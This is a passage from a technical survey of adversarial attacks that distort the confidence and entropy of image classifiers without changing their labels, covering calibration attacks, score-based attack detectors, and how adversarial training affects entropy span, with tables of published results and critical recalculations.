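A related result comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah et al., 2026) tests how well two measures taken under an ordinary prompt predict which answers will still be correct under an altered one. The measures are the entropy over the answer letters and the probability of the correct letter. When the altered prompt suppressed the written reasoning of one model, SpaceR, the AUROC was 0.958 for the probability and 0.732 for entropy.

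With misleading text, the difference was smaller. When the reasoning began with a false statement, the AUROC was 0.945 for the probability of the correct answer and 0.778 for entropy. When the prompt included a false caption, the AUROCs were 0.722 and 0.638. For another model, Vision-R1, entropy was slightly better under false reasoning, at 0.657 compared with 0.637 for the probability. The comparison favours the probability because computing it requires the correct answer, which a user does not have. When a model is confidently wrong, its entropy is low, but so is the probability it gives the correct letter, and it will probably still be wrong when the text is misleading.

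## Attacks that change confidence and keep the label

Robust accuracy drops only when an attack changes the predicted class, so it does not detect attacks that change only the probabilities. These attacks matter when a person reviews only the low-confidence predictions, because an attacker can raise the model's confidence in wrong predictions and lower it in correct ones.

### Reversing the order of confidence

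Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that does this. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, using a single step like that of FGSM:

$$x' = x - s\,\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, m(x)\bigr)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $s$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong. If the step changes the predicted class, the attack halves $\epsilon$ and repeats the step, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, the attack leaves the image unaltered, so accuracy cannot change. The attacker needs to know the correct class of every image or have another accurate model to supply it.

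Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by the area under the risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions kept when a user keeps only the most confident ones, and risk is the error rate among those kept. The area is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For a model with error rate $r$, a random ordering gives an area of about $r$, and the worst ordering, with every wrong prediction ranked above every correct one, gives about $r(1-\ln r)$.

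One of the attacked models was EfficientNetB0, a convolutional network with 77.67% accuracy on ImageNet. A random ordering of its predictions would give an area of 0.22, and the worst ordering would give 0.56. The table shows results for the attack with full access to the model.

| Budget | Risk–coverage area | NLL (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.958 | 77.67 |
| 0.00005 | 0.081 | 1.000 | 77.67 |
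| 0.0005 | 0.292 | 1.416 | 77.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.553 | 2.837 | 77.67 |

At an attack budget of 0.0005, ranking predictions by the model's confidence is already worse than ranking them at random. At 0.005, the ranking is nearly as bad as it can be, and almost all of the 20% most confident predictions are wrong. The results are similar for the other four convolutional networks in the experiment.

A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. But the attack also works with larger perturbations and without access to the victim's gradients. This version computes the gradient on ten ResNet50 networks and uses only the victim's predicted class. With a budget of 0.05, its perturbations averaged about 7 brightness steps and raised EfficientNetB0's area to 0.301.

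Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked an EfficientNetB0 trained on adversarial images. The training helped at a budget of 0.0005, where the area was 0.145, half that of the ordinary network, but not at 0.005, where the area was 0.570. Their conclusion that the training gave no significant protection is therefore slightly too pessimistic.

### Four forms of calibration attack

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested a vision transformer as well as a convolutional network. Their under-confidence attack minimises the lead of the predicted class $k$,

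$$p_k(x') - \max_{j\neq k} p_j(x')$$

and accepts only changes that keep $k$ on top. The over-confidence attack minimises $1-p_k(x')$ under the same condition. The maximum-miscalibration attack applies the under-confidence attack to correct predictions and the over-confidence attack to wrong ones, much as Galil and El-Yaniv did. The random-confidence attack draws a target confidence for each image and moves the output towards it, which makes the confidence nearly meaningless but leaves it looking plausible.

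As an illustration, suppose a classifier for three kinds of traffic sign receives a picture of a stop sign, and an attacker can produce any of these outputs:

| Output | Stop | Yield | No entry | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.59 | 0.11 |
| Partly spread | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Two classes nearly tied | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
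| Three classes nearly tied | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.10 |

The predicted class is "stop" in every row, while the entropy rises from 0.11 nats almost to its maximum of $\ln 3$. The output with the smallest logit gap does not have the highest entropy, because the attacker can close the gap by raising the logit of one rival class but has to raise the logits of both rivals to maximise entropy.

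This difference helps explain why the measured ECE stays below its theoretical limit. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the maximum-miscalibration attack can raise ECE to at most $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. Reaching that limit requires a confidence of 1 on every wrong prediction and $1/K$ on every correct one. For a model with 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, the limit is 0.99, but the measured ECE was 0.606.

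Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. The objective probably contributes too. The attack stops once the top two probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, and the confidence may still be close to 0.5 at that point. If every correct prediction ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, ECE would be only $1-0.881/2=0.56$.

### A ViT and a ResNet under attack

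Obadinma and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and ResNet-50, pre-trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned both models on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (about 9,000 pictures of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They then attacked 500 test images from each dataset with a modified Square Attack, using a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The table gives ECE averaged over three training runs.

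| Dataset and model | Accuracy (%) | Clean | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 88.1 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 93.5 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 96.6 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Caltech-101, ViT-B/16 | 96.1 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
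| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 94.7 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The over-confidence attack did much less damage than the others because these models are rarely wrong. It lowered ECE in four of the six cases, and in all four the model was under-confident on clean images. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the ViT had an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 93.5%, and the attack raised its confidence to 0.97. The attack can still do harm when it lowers ECE, because it also raises the confidence of wrong predictions.

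The ViT was more miscalibrated than the ResNet after the under-confidence and maximum-miscalibration attacks on all three datasets. But its ECE was also higher before the attacks, and neither model's ECE consistently rose more than the other's. The maximum-miscalibration attack raised ECE by about 0.55 for both models on CIFAR-100, by 0.36 for the ResNet and 0.28 for the ViT on Caltech-101, and by 0.40 for the ResNet and 0.48 for the ViT on GTSRB.

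A ten-step PGD version also left the ViT with a higher ECE than the ResNet on every dataset. Under the maximum-miscalibration form, the ECEs for the ViT and the ResNet were 0.260 and 0.187 on CIFAR-100, 0.488 and 0.375 on Caltech-101, and 0.302 and 0.226 on GTSRB. This version is probably far from the strongest attack, because it discards most of each update to avoid changing the label. It does less damage than Square Attack on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, even though it uses gradients. Under PGD, the maximum-miscalibration form gives a slightly lower ECE than the under-confidence form for both models on all three datasets, although it should be the most damaging form.

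Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.8, lowering it by ten points took an average of 6.5 queries on the ResNet and 8.8 on the ViT, while raising it by ten points took 9.8 on the ResNet and 55.8 on the ViT. The softmax explains some of this difference. With two classes, going from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the logit gap by 0.81, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 changes it by 0.54. That ratio of 1.5 matches the ratio of queries for the ResNet but is far too small to explain the ratio for the ViT, so something else must make the ViT's confidence hard to raise.

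### Clean calibration as a predictor

Obadinma and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with models of several sizes. The maximum-miscalibration results cover three ResNets, two ViTs and three Swins. Their ECE ranged from 0.026 to 0.064 on clean images and from 0.461 to 0.616 after the Square Attack version of the attack. The eight models rank in the same order by ECE before and after the attack, with Swin-Large lowest and ViT-B/16 highest.

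This match is weak evidence because many of the differences in clean ECE are smaller than the variation between training runs. The rank correlation falls to about 0.35 under the PGD version, with a ninth model included. Clean calibration also does not predict vulnerability across datasets. The ViT on Caltech-101 had by far the highest clean ECE, but after the attack its ECE was lower than that of either model on CIFAR-100.

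Temperature scaling is a more direct test because it changes only the calibration. It reduced the ViT's clean ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.064 to 0.014, but the attack still raised it to 0.568, compared with 0.616 without scaling. For the ResNet, scaling reduced the clean ECE from 0.052 to 0.034, but the ECE after the attack was slightly higher with scaling (0.643) than without it (0.606).

This failure is unsurprising for the under-confidence attack, because if the attack leaves the two largest logits tied, they stay tied after division by any temperature, and the confidence cannot exceed 0.5. Good calibration on clean images therefore offers little protection by itself, even if the better-calibrated models in this group happened to suffer less under one attack.

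### Defences and recalibration

Obadinma and colleagues tested the defences against the Square Attack version of maximum miscalibration. The table gives the resulting ECE for some of them.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | Caltech-101, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.397 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.568 | 0.347 | 0.313 |
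| Spline recalibration | 0.681 | 0.405 | 0.104 | 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.519 | 0.079 | 0.229 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.537 | 0.264 | 0.316 |
| Misleading outputs (AAA) | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.196 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.068 |

Spline recalibration, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy, worked well on Caltech-101 but made the ResNet worse on CIFAR-100. Ordinary adversarial training helped more than training on calibration attacks, though it lowered the ResNet's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. Obadinma and colleagues also tested three highly robust networks from a public leaderboard. The networks' ECE was only 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack, but it had already been 0.137 to 0.190 on clean images.

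AAA, short for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers", slightly changes the outputs so that an attacker who relies on queries searches in the wrong direction. It would not mislead an attacker who can read the original logits, so its success against Square Attack may not carry over to attacks that use gradients. It also worsened calibration on clean images, raising the ViT's ECE to 0.106 on CIFAR-100 and 0.189 on Caltech-101.

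Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. It divides the confidence scale into 15 equal bins and maps every prediction into the top three or four, so no prediction has a confidence below about 0.73. For an accurate model, this almost guarantees a moderate ECE.

However, compression does not undo the main harm of the attack. It keeps the predictions in roughly the same order of confidence, so wrong predictions that the attack ranked above correct ones stay there. A user who keeps only the most confident predictions would get nearly the same errors as before. A model that gave its overall accuracy as the confidence of every prediction would have an ECE close to zero and be just as useless for choosing which predictions to keep. The risk–coverage area would show the problem,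 but Obadinma and colleagues report only calibration errors for the defences.

Averaging the outputs of the ViT and the ResNet did not reliably help either. When the PGD under-confidence attack targeted the ViT alone, the combined model's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, while its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048.

Those figures imply that many of the combined model's predictions changed, so an attack that preserves one model's labels can still change another's. Obadinma and colleagues also report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov error of 0.014. This error cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of average confidence and must have fallen to about 64%.

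### Detecting attacks from class scores

Detectors can also use the output probabilities to find ordinary attacks that change the label. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (Uelwer, Michels and De Candido, 2021) compares two such detectors. The simpler one, which Kwon and colleagues had proposed, applies a threshold to the difference between the two highest class scores. The other is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can learn curved boundaries, trained on the scores of all classes.

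They tested both on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector correctly labelled as clean or attacked. Besides familiar attacks, the table includes the basic iterative method (BIM), a repeated form of FGSM, and the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class.

| Attack | VGG19, threshold | VGG19, SVM | ResNet18, threshold | ResNet18, SVM |
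|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.60 | 82.08 | 70.40 | 72.58 |
| BIM | 85.20 | 98.70 | 85.48 | 89.48 |
| Boundary | 97.53 | 96.30 | 97.20 | 96.28 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.90 | 90.05 | 93.53 | 93.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner and BIM, mixed | 67.38 | 89.90 | 70.45 | 88.30 |

The threshold works well for each of the last two attacks alone but poorly for the mixture. A likely reason is that Carlini–Wagner tends to leave small gaps and BIM large ones, so one threshold cannot separate clean images from both. The SVM can flag both very small and unusually large gaps and can also use the other classes' scores.

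Uelwer and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but their accuracies allow a rough estimate. If half the test images are clean, as in the training set, the false-positive rate and the rate of missed attacks add up to twice the error rate. For Carlini–Wagner on ResNet18, that sum is 12.8%, so an even split would give 6.4% for each. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 incoming images were adversarial, the SVM would catch about nine of them and raise about 640 false alarms.

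For the vision transformers in Lemarchant and colleagues' experiment, the entropy histograms limit how well any detector based on entropy alone could work. If $BC$ is the Bhattacharyya coefficient between the clean and attacked histograms, then for any rule that uses only the histogram bins,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \sqrt{1-BC^2}$$

ViT-S/16 had a coefficient of 0.97 under PGD at a budget of 0.01, which makes the right-hand side 0.24. At a false-positive rate of 5%, such a rule could catch at most about 29% of the attacked images. For T2T-ViT-t, with a coefficient of 0.91, the limit is about 46%. The actual rates could be much lower. A detector that uses all the class scores, like the SVM, might do better, because entropy doesn't show which classes received the probability.

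### Attackers who know the detector

All these detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knows that the detector uses entropy can add entropy to the objective and search for a misclassified image whose entropy is typical of clean images. The same approach applies to the SVM, because its output changes smoothly with the class scores. The extra condition can make the attack fail more often, as Kalita and Singh found with their consistency check. Measuring how much more often it fails requires attacks designed against the detector, which Uelwer and colleagues did not run.

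Galil and El-Yaniv show that entropy is easy to attack without changing the predicted label. They used MobileNetV2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and computed the entropy of the average output over 30 passes. Attacking this entropy with a budget of 0.005 raised the area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.094 to 0.588. Attacking the maximum probability from a single pass without dropout raised it further, to 0.623, even though the user still ranked predictions by entropy. The attacker therefore did not need to know which uncertainty measure the user had chosen.

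Detectors that examine a network's internal features can also miss attacks that leave the label unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues tested three such detectors on ResNet-50: one based on the local dimensionality of the features, one on their distance from typical training features, and one on their frequency content. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating attacked from clean CIFAR-100 images.

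| Detector | Square Attack, ordinary | Square Attack, under-confidence | Square Attack, over-confidence | PGD, ordinary | PGD, under-confidence | PGD, over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimensionality | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| Feature distance | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| Frequency content | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |

Every detector did worse on the calibration attacks, and two results were close to the 50% expected from random guessing. However, the frequency detector still did well on traffic signs, reaching 94.8% against the PGD under-confidence attack and 99.0% against the over-confidence attack, compared with 99.4% against ordinary PGD.

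## Adversarially trained models and the range of entropy an attacker can reach

Obadinma and colleagues used calibration attacks to raise the ECE of an ordinary ViT and ResNet to about 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its predicted class when an attacker changes the pixels, so it may also limit how far the attacker can move the probabilities. Robust networks tend to have more diffuse outputs than ordinary ones, but this doesn't establish whether the extra entropy contributes to their robustness.

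### Robust and ordinary networks in pairs

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The robust networks came from the public *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard, which ranks published models by robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers trained the ordinary networks themselves without external data, even where the robust network had used it. The two networks in a pair can therefore differ in more than adversarial training.

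On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD, they were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The robust networks were less confident overall but remained more confident in their correct predictions. The table gives the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish correct from wrong predictions in six CIFAR-10 networks.

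| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial, learned activation function | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

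An AUROC of 0.094 means that confidence is usually higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, although this value is probably based on very few correct predictions. On clean images, adversarial training lowered confidence but did not make it a better guide to errors, since the ordinary networks have the higher AUROC in both groups.

Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. Other work in this field uses the term differently. A network that gives every image a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its over-confidence by this definition is 0.6. Lowering every confidence to 0.4 would improve the score to 0.4 but make the network under-confident.

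*RobustBench* reports that, on clean images, most networks trained against per-pixel attacks are significantly under-confident, with a fitted temperature below 1. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averages 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network, and reaches 70% in one case. Temperature scaling narrows the difference but does not remove it.

Grabinski and colleagues' averages for clean CIFAR-10 images point the other way, with an ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The value for the robust networks agrees with the leaderboard's, but the other is hard to believe. In any bin, accuracy and confidence cannot differ by more than the larger of their distances from 1, so

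$$\text{ECE} \le (1-\text{accuracy}) + (1-\text{average confidence})$$

Most of the ordinary networks are about 95% accurate. At that accuracy, an ECE of 0.67 would require an average confidence of at most 0.38, which contradicts the high confidence the same study found.

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also supports the lower value. It reports an ECE of 2.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 16.6% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training can worsen calibration on the clean images while improving it on the corrupted ones, as we would expect if the training makes a network under-confident and corruption then lowers its accuracy.

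For transformers, the paired comparison offers no direct evidence, because all its ImageNet models are ResNets.

### Why adversarial training raises entropy

Ledda and colleagues derive the effect for two classes. Consider an ambiguous image that belongs to class A with probability $z$ and otherwise to class B. The network gives A a probability of $\alpha$ on the clean image. During adversarial training, the attacker knows the label and lowers the probability of the labelled class by $\beta$. The average loss is then

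$$L(\alpha) = -z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z\,(1-\alpha-\beta) = (1-z)\,(\alpha-\beta)$$

and solving for $\alpha$ gives the best output on the clean image:

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best probability for A is $0.95 - 0.2\times0.9 = 0.77$, compared with 0.95 under ordinary training. The output entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54 nats. Under attack, the network gives A a probability of 0.57 when A is the label, and gives B only 0.03 when B is the label.

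The same result can be written as $\alpha = (1-2\beta)\,z + \beta$, which is the formula for label smoothing with two classes and $\varepsilon = 2\beta$. In this model, an attacker who can move 0.2 of the probability has the same effect on the clean output as label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a training process that reaches equilibrium, where neither the network nor the attacker can improve. It also uses the larger of the two classes' $\beta$ values for both classes and treats it as independent of $\alpha$. The independence assumption is the hardest to accept, because if the network kept $\alpha$ at 0.95, the attacker would have to lower B's probability from 0.05 to −0.15, which is impossible.

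A real attack changes the logits, and its effect on entropy depends on how the change scales. The table shows the output that minimises average loss for $z = 0.95$ under different assumptions about the attacker.

| Effect of the attack | Best clean probability for A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Moves the probability by 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Moves the logit gap by 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
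| Moves the logit gap by 80% of its clean size | 0.79 | 0.51 |

If every attack moves the logit gap by exactly 1, the network does best by widening the clean gap, and its entropy falls. Entropy rises in the last row because a wider clean gap also lets the attacker move the gap further, so the network can limit its worst losses only by shrinking all its logits. The two-class theorem therefore describes one plausible case and doesn't prove that adversarial training must raise entropy.

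A more general reason is that adversarial training fits the network's probabilities to attacked images, on which it makes more mistakes than on clean ones. Confidence that matches its accuracy on attacked images will be too low for clean images, unless the attack lowers confidence as much as it lowers accuracy. There are exceptions, such as a text classifier that Raina and colleagues trained adversarially with normalised gradients. Its average confidence was 99.91% even on attacked reviews.

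### How to measure the span

Most attacks on confidence have a specific aim, such as raising it on wrong predictions. Ledda and colleagues instead estimate the whole range of entropy an attacker can reach. For each image, they look for one perturbation $\delta^{\downarrow}$ that lowers the entropy as far as possible and another, $\delta^{\uparrow}$, that raises it as far as possible. The mean uncertainty span is the average difference over the test images:

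$$\text{MUS} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})) - H(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow}))\bigr]$$

A second score averages the square of this difference, which gives more weight to images with a wide span.

Neither attack works on the entropy directly. To lower it, the attacker raises the probability of the class that the network already predicts. To raise it, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the output,

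$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x+\delta)$$

The attacker needs no correct labels for either, and may change the predicted class.

The second objective can favour the wrong output because it heavily penalises any class with a tiny probability. With ten classes, an even split over nine of them with $10^{-9}$ on the tenth has an entropy of 2.20 nats and a loss of 4.05. An output of 0.73 on one class and 0.03 on each of the others has a lower entropy, 1.18 nats, but also a lower loss, 3.19. Even if the search works perfectly, the measured span is therefore a lower limit on the span an attacker could achieve.

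Ledda and colleagues tested 15 robust CIFAR-10 models and 8 robust ImageNet models from the leaderboard, attacking 8,000 test images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

They expected adversarial training to raise the lowest entropy an attacker can reach and lower the highest. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who cannot reach the boundary cannot reach maximum entropy. This protection is weaker with more classes, because entropy can be high even away from a decision boundary. For example, an output of 0.4 on the top class and 0.067 on each of nine others has an entropy of 1.99 nats, out of a possible 2.30, although the top class is six times as probable as any other.

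At the lower end, they argue that a higher starting entropy makes a given low value harder to reach. This is true if the attacker can lower the entropy only by a fixed amount. But a high starting entropy also leaves more room for the entropy to fall, so it does not by itself imply a narrow range.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Positive signed calibration errors below mean under-confidence, as in the other signed errors used here. Ledda and colleagues state the same reading, but they print the formula as expected minus observed probability, which amounts to confidence minus accuracy and would make positive values mean over-confidence. The printed formula appears to have its sign reversed, since most of their calibration curves lie above the diagonal, where accuracy exceeds confidence.

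The table shows 7 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, ordered by span.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Signed calibration error | Mean span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C10, WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE | 93.73 | 64.20 | −0.01 | 0.149 |
| C2, ResNet-18 | 85.71 | 52.48 | +0.39 | 0.335 |
| C11, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | +0.27 | 0.368 |
| C4, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 | +0.09 | 0.555 |
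| C3, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.38 | +0.10 | 0.614 |
| C1, ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 49.25 | +0.09 | 0.821 |
| C14, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69 | 63.89 | +0.15 | 0.920 |

Fourteen of the 15 networks are under-confident on clean images, but by widely varying amounts. C1, C3, C4 and one other network have an average clean entropy of about 0.6 nats, and most of their outputs have entropy close to zero. In C11 and three other networks, clean entropies are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats. Networks that lose more accuracy under attack are not reliably more under-confident. C1 loses 38 points and has a signed error of +0.09, while C11 loses 22 points and has a signed error of +0.27. Adversarially trained networks can evidently differ a lot in how diffuse their outputs are.

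When the attacker tried to raise the entropy of C1, C3, C4 and the similar fourth network, the images split into two groups, with some staying near 0.1 nats and others moving to about 1.6. An average span doesn't show how much the attacker's effect varies between images.

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones. They mixed the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never learned, and lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images. For C14, the AUROC for separating the two groups by entropy fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the unfamiliar images tended to have lower entropy than the familiar ones. For C4 it fell from 0.830 to 0.676, and it fell similarly for the other four networks tested. C14 also had the widest entropy span on familiar images.

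### Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet on ImageNet

The ImageNet models are the most relevant here because they include two robust Swin transformers. The last three columns give the calibration error on clean images, after the entropy-lowering attack, and after the entropy-raising attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean error | Error, entropy lowered | Error, entropy raised | Mean span (nats) |
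|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.24 | 1.35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.02 | 55.82 | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.27 | 1.61 |
| Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.27 | 1.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.92 | 25.32 | +0.11 | −0.12 | +0.20 | 1.85 |
| ResNet-50 (I3) | 64.02 | 34.96 | +0.08 | −0.15 | +0.20 | 1.93 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 56.16 | +0.19 | +0.01 | +0.31 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-50 (I4) | 55.62 | 26.24 | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.11 | 2.03 |
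| ResNet-50 (I1) | 62.56 | 29.22 | +0.06 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 2.27 |

A span of 1.35 nats means the attacker can typically multiply the equivalent number of equally likely classes by about four. For the ResNet-50 in the last row, the factor is nearly ten. An attacker can therefore change the entropy considerably in even the best of these networks.

Ledda and colleagues call both the Swins and the ConvNeXts transformers and conclude that all of them except Swin-B do better than the ResNets. But ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and it has the two narrowest spans. Its span is narrower than Swin's by 0.45 nats for the large version and 0.32 for the base version. Swin-B's span is almost the same as one ResNet-50's and wider than ResNet-18's. The table is therefore no evidence that self-attention helps. All four Swins and ConvNeXts come from a single 2023 project, whose training recipe could explain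 their advantage over the older ResNets.

The entropy-lowering attack raises average confidence less for Swin-L than for the other models. The attack reinforces the class already predicted, so accuracy should hardly change, and any fall in the signed error equals the rise in average confidence. That rise is 0.23 to 0.27 for the ResNets, 0.14 to 0.18 for the ConvNeXts and Swin-B, and only 0.09 for Swin-L. Swin-L's wide span must therefore come mostly from images whose entropy the attacker can raise.

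The four Swin and ConvNeXt models are more under-confident on clean images than the three ResNet-50s because their accuracy is 12 to 23 points higher, with much the same confidence. Their average confidence, calculated by subtracting the signed error from the accuracy, is 0.57 to 0.63, compared with about 0.57 for the ResNet-50s.

Under-confidence also limits how much the entropy-lowering attack harms calibration. The attack moves Swin-B's signed error from +0.19 to +0.01, leaving the model almost perfectly calibrated on average. Ledda and colleagues count this as natural robustness to over-confidence attacks, although the attack still raised Swin-B's average confidence by 0.18.

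It is uncertain how much of the under-confidence comes from adversarial training, because ordinary ConvNeXts are under-confident too, and Kim and colleagues found the same for an ordinary Swin-T. The robust ConvNeXts' errors of 0.16 and 0.17 are larger than the ECEs reported for ordinary ConvNeXts, but the comparison involves different sets of weights.

### Whether a narrow span goes with robust accuracy

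Ledda and colleagues see a slight correlation between a narrow span and high robust accuracy. The rank correlation computed from their table is 0.43 for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 0.55 for the 8 ImageNet networks. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which would require about 0.52 and 0.74 with so few networks. Several networks also share authors and training methods, so they are not independent observations.

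C10 has the narrowest span but only the seventh-highest robust accuracy, which the leaderboard bases on adversarial images transferred from another model. Its neural ODE, a component that computes features by solving a differential equation, is known to cause gradient masking, so PGD may have failed to change its output entropy. Ledda and colleagues mark its span as unreliable for this reason.

C2 has the second-narrowest span but ranks 13th in robust accuracy, and gradient masking is not recorded as the reason. It is also the most under-confident model, with an average confidence of about 0.47. Its accuracy does not explain its low confidence, since C1 is only about a point more accurate and has an average confidence of 0.78. The correlation on CIFAR-10 rises to 0.70 without C10 and C2, but there is no good reason to leave out C2.

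C2 fits well with a different pattern, in which a narrow span goes with under-confidence. With only C10 removed, the rank correlation between a narrow span and under-confidence is 0.84, compared with 0.44 between a narrow span and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the span is therefore a better indicator of how diffuse a robust network's clean outputs are than of how well it resists attacks on its label. On ImageNet the two correlations are nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.55.

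Temperature shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker can move a two-class network's logit gap anywhere between 1 and 5 but cannot make it negative. The predicted class is safe at every temperature, but the span changes enormously:

| Temperature | Lowest entropy (nats) | Highest entropy (nats) | Span (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.582 | 0.542 |
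| 10 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.029 |

A network can have a tiny span because its outputs are all nearly one-hot or all nearly uniform. Fitting a temperature to each network before measuring its span would remove much of this effect and would probably widen C2's span considerably.

All 23 models were adversarially trained, so the tables cannot show how much narrower their entropy spans are than those of ordinary networks. Ledda and colleagues rely on their earlier work for that comparison, in which a small perturbation was enough to give unfamiliar images lower entropy than any familiar image.

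### Rewarding high entropy during training

If high entropy itself made a network robust, it should be enough to reward entropy in the loss. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tried this on ResNet-18 and other convolutional networks. For an output $p$ and correct class $y$, they minimised

$$-\ln p_y - \lambda H(p)$$

with $\lambda = 2$. This is a very strong reward. On CIFAR-10, the best output gives the correct class about 0.33 and each of the others 0.074, which has an entropy of 2.10 nats out of a possible 2.30. They set label smoothing to 0.74 in a comparison network so that its targets would be the same.

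The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attacker made the transferred images on a separate network and then tried them on the network being tested. The separate network was adversarially trained if the tested network was, and an ordinary one if not.

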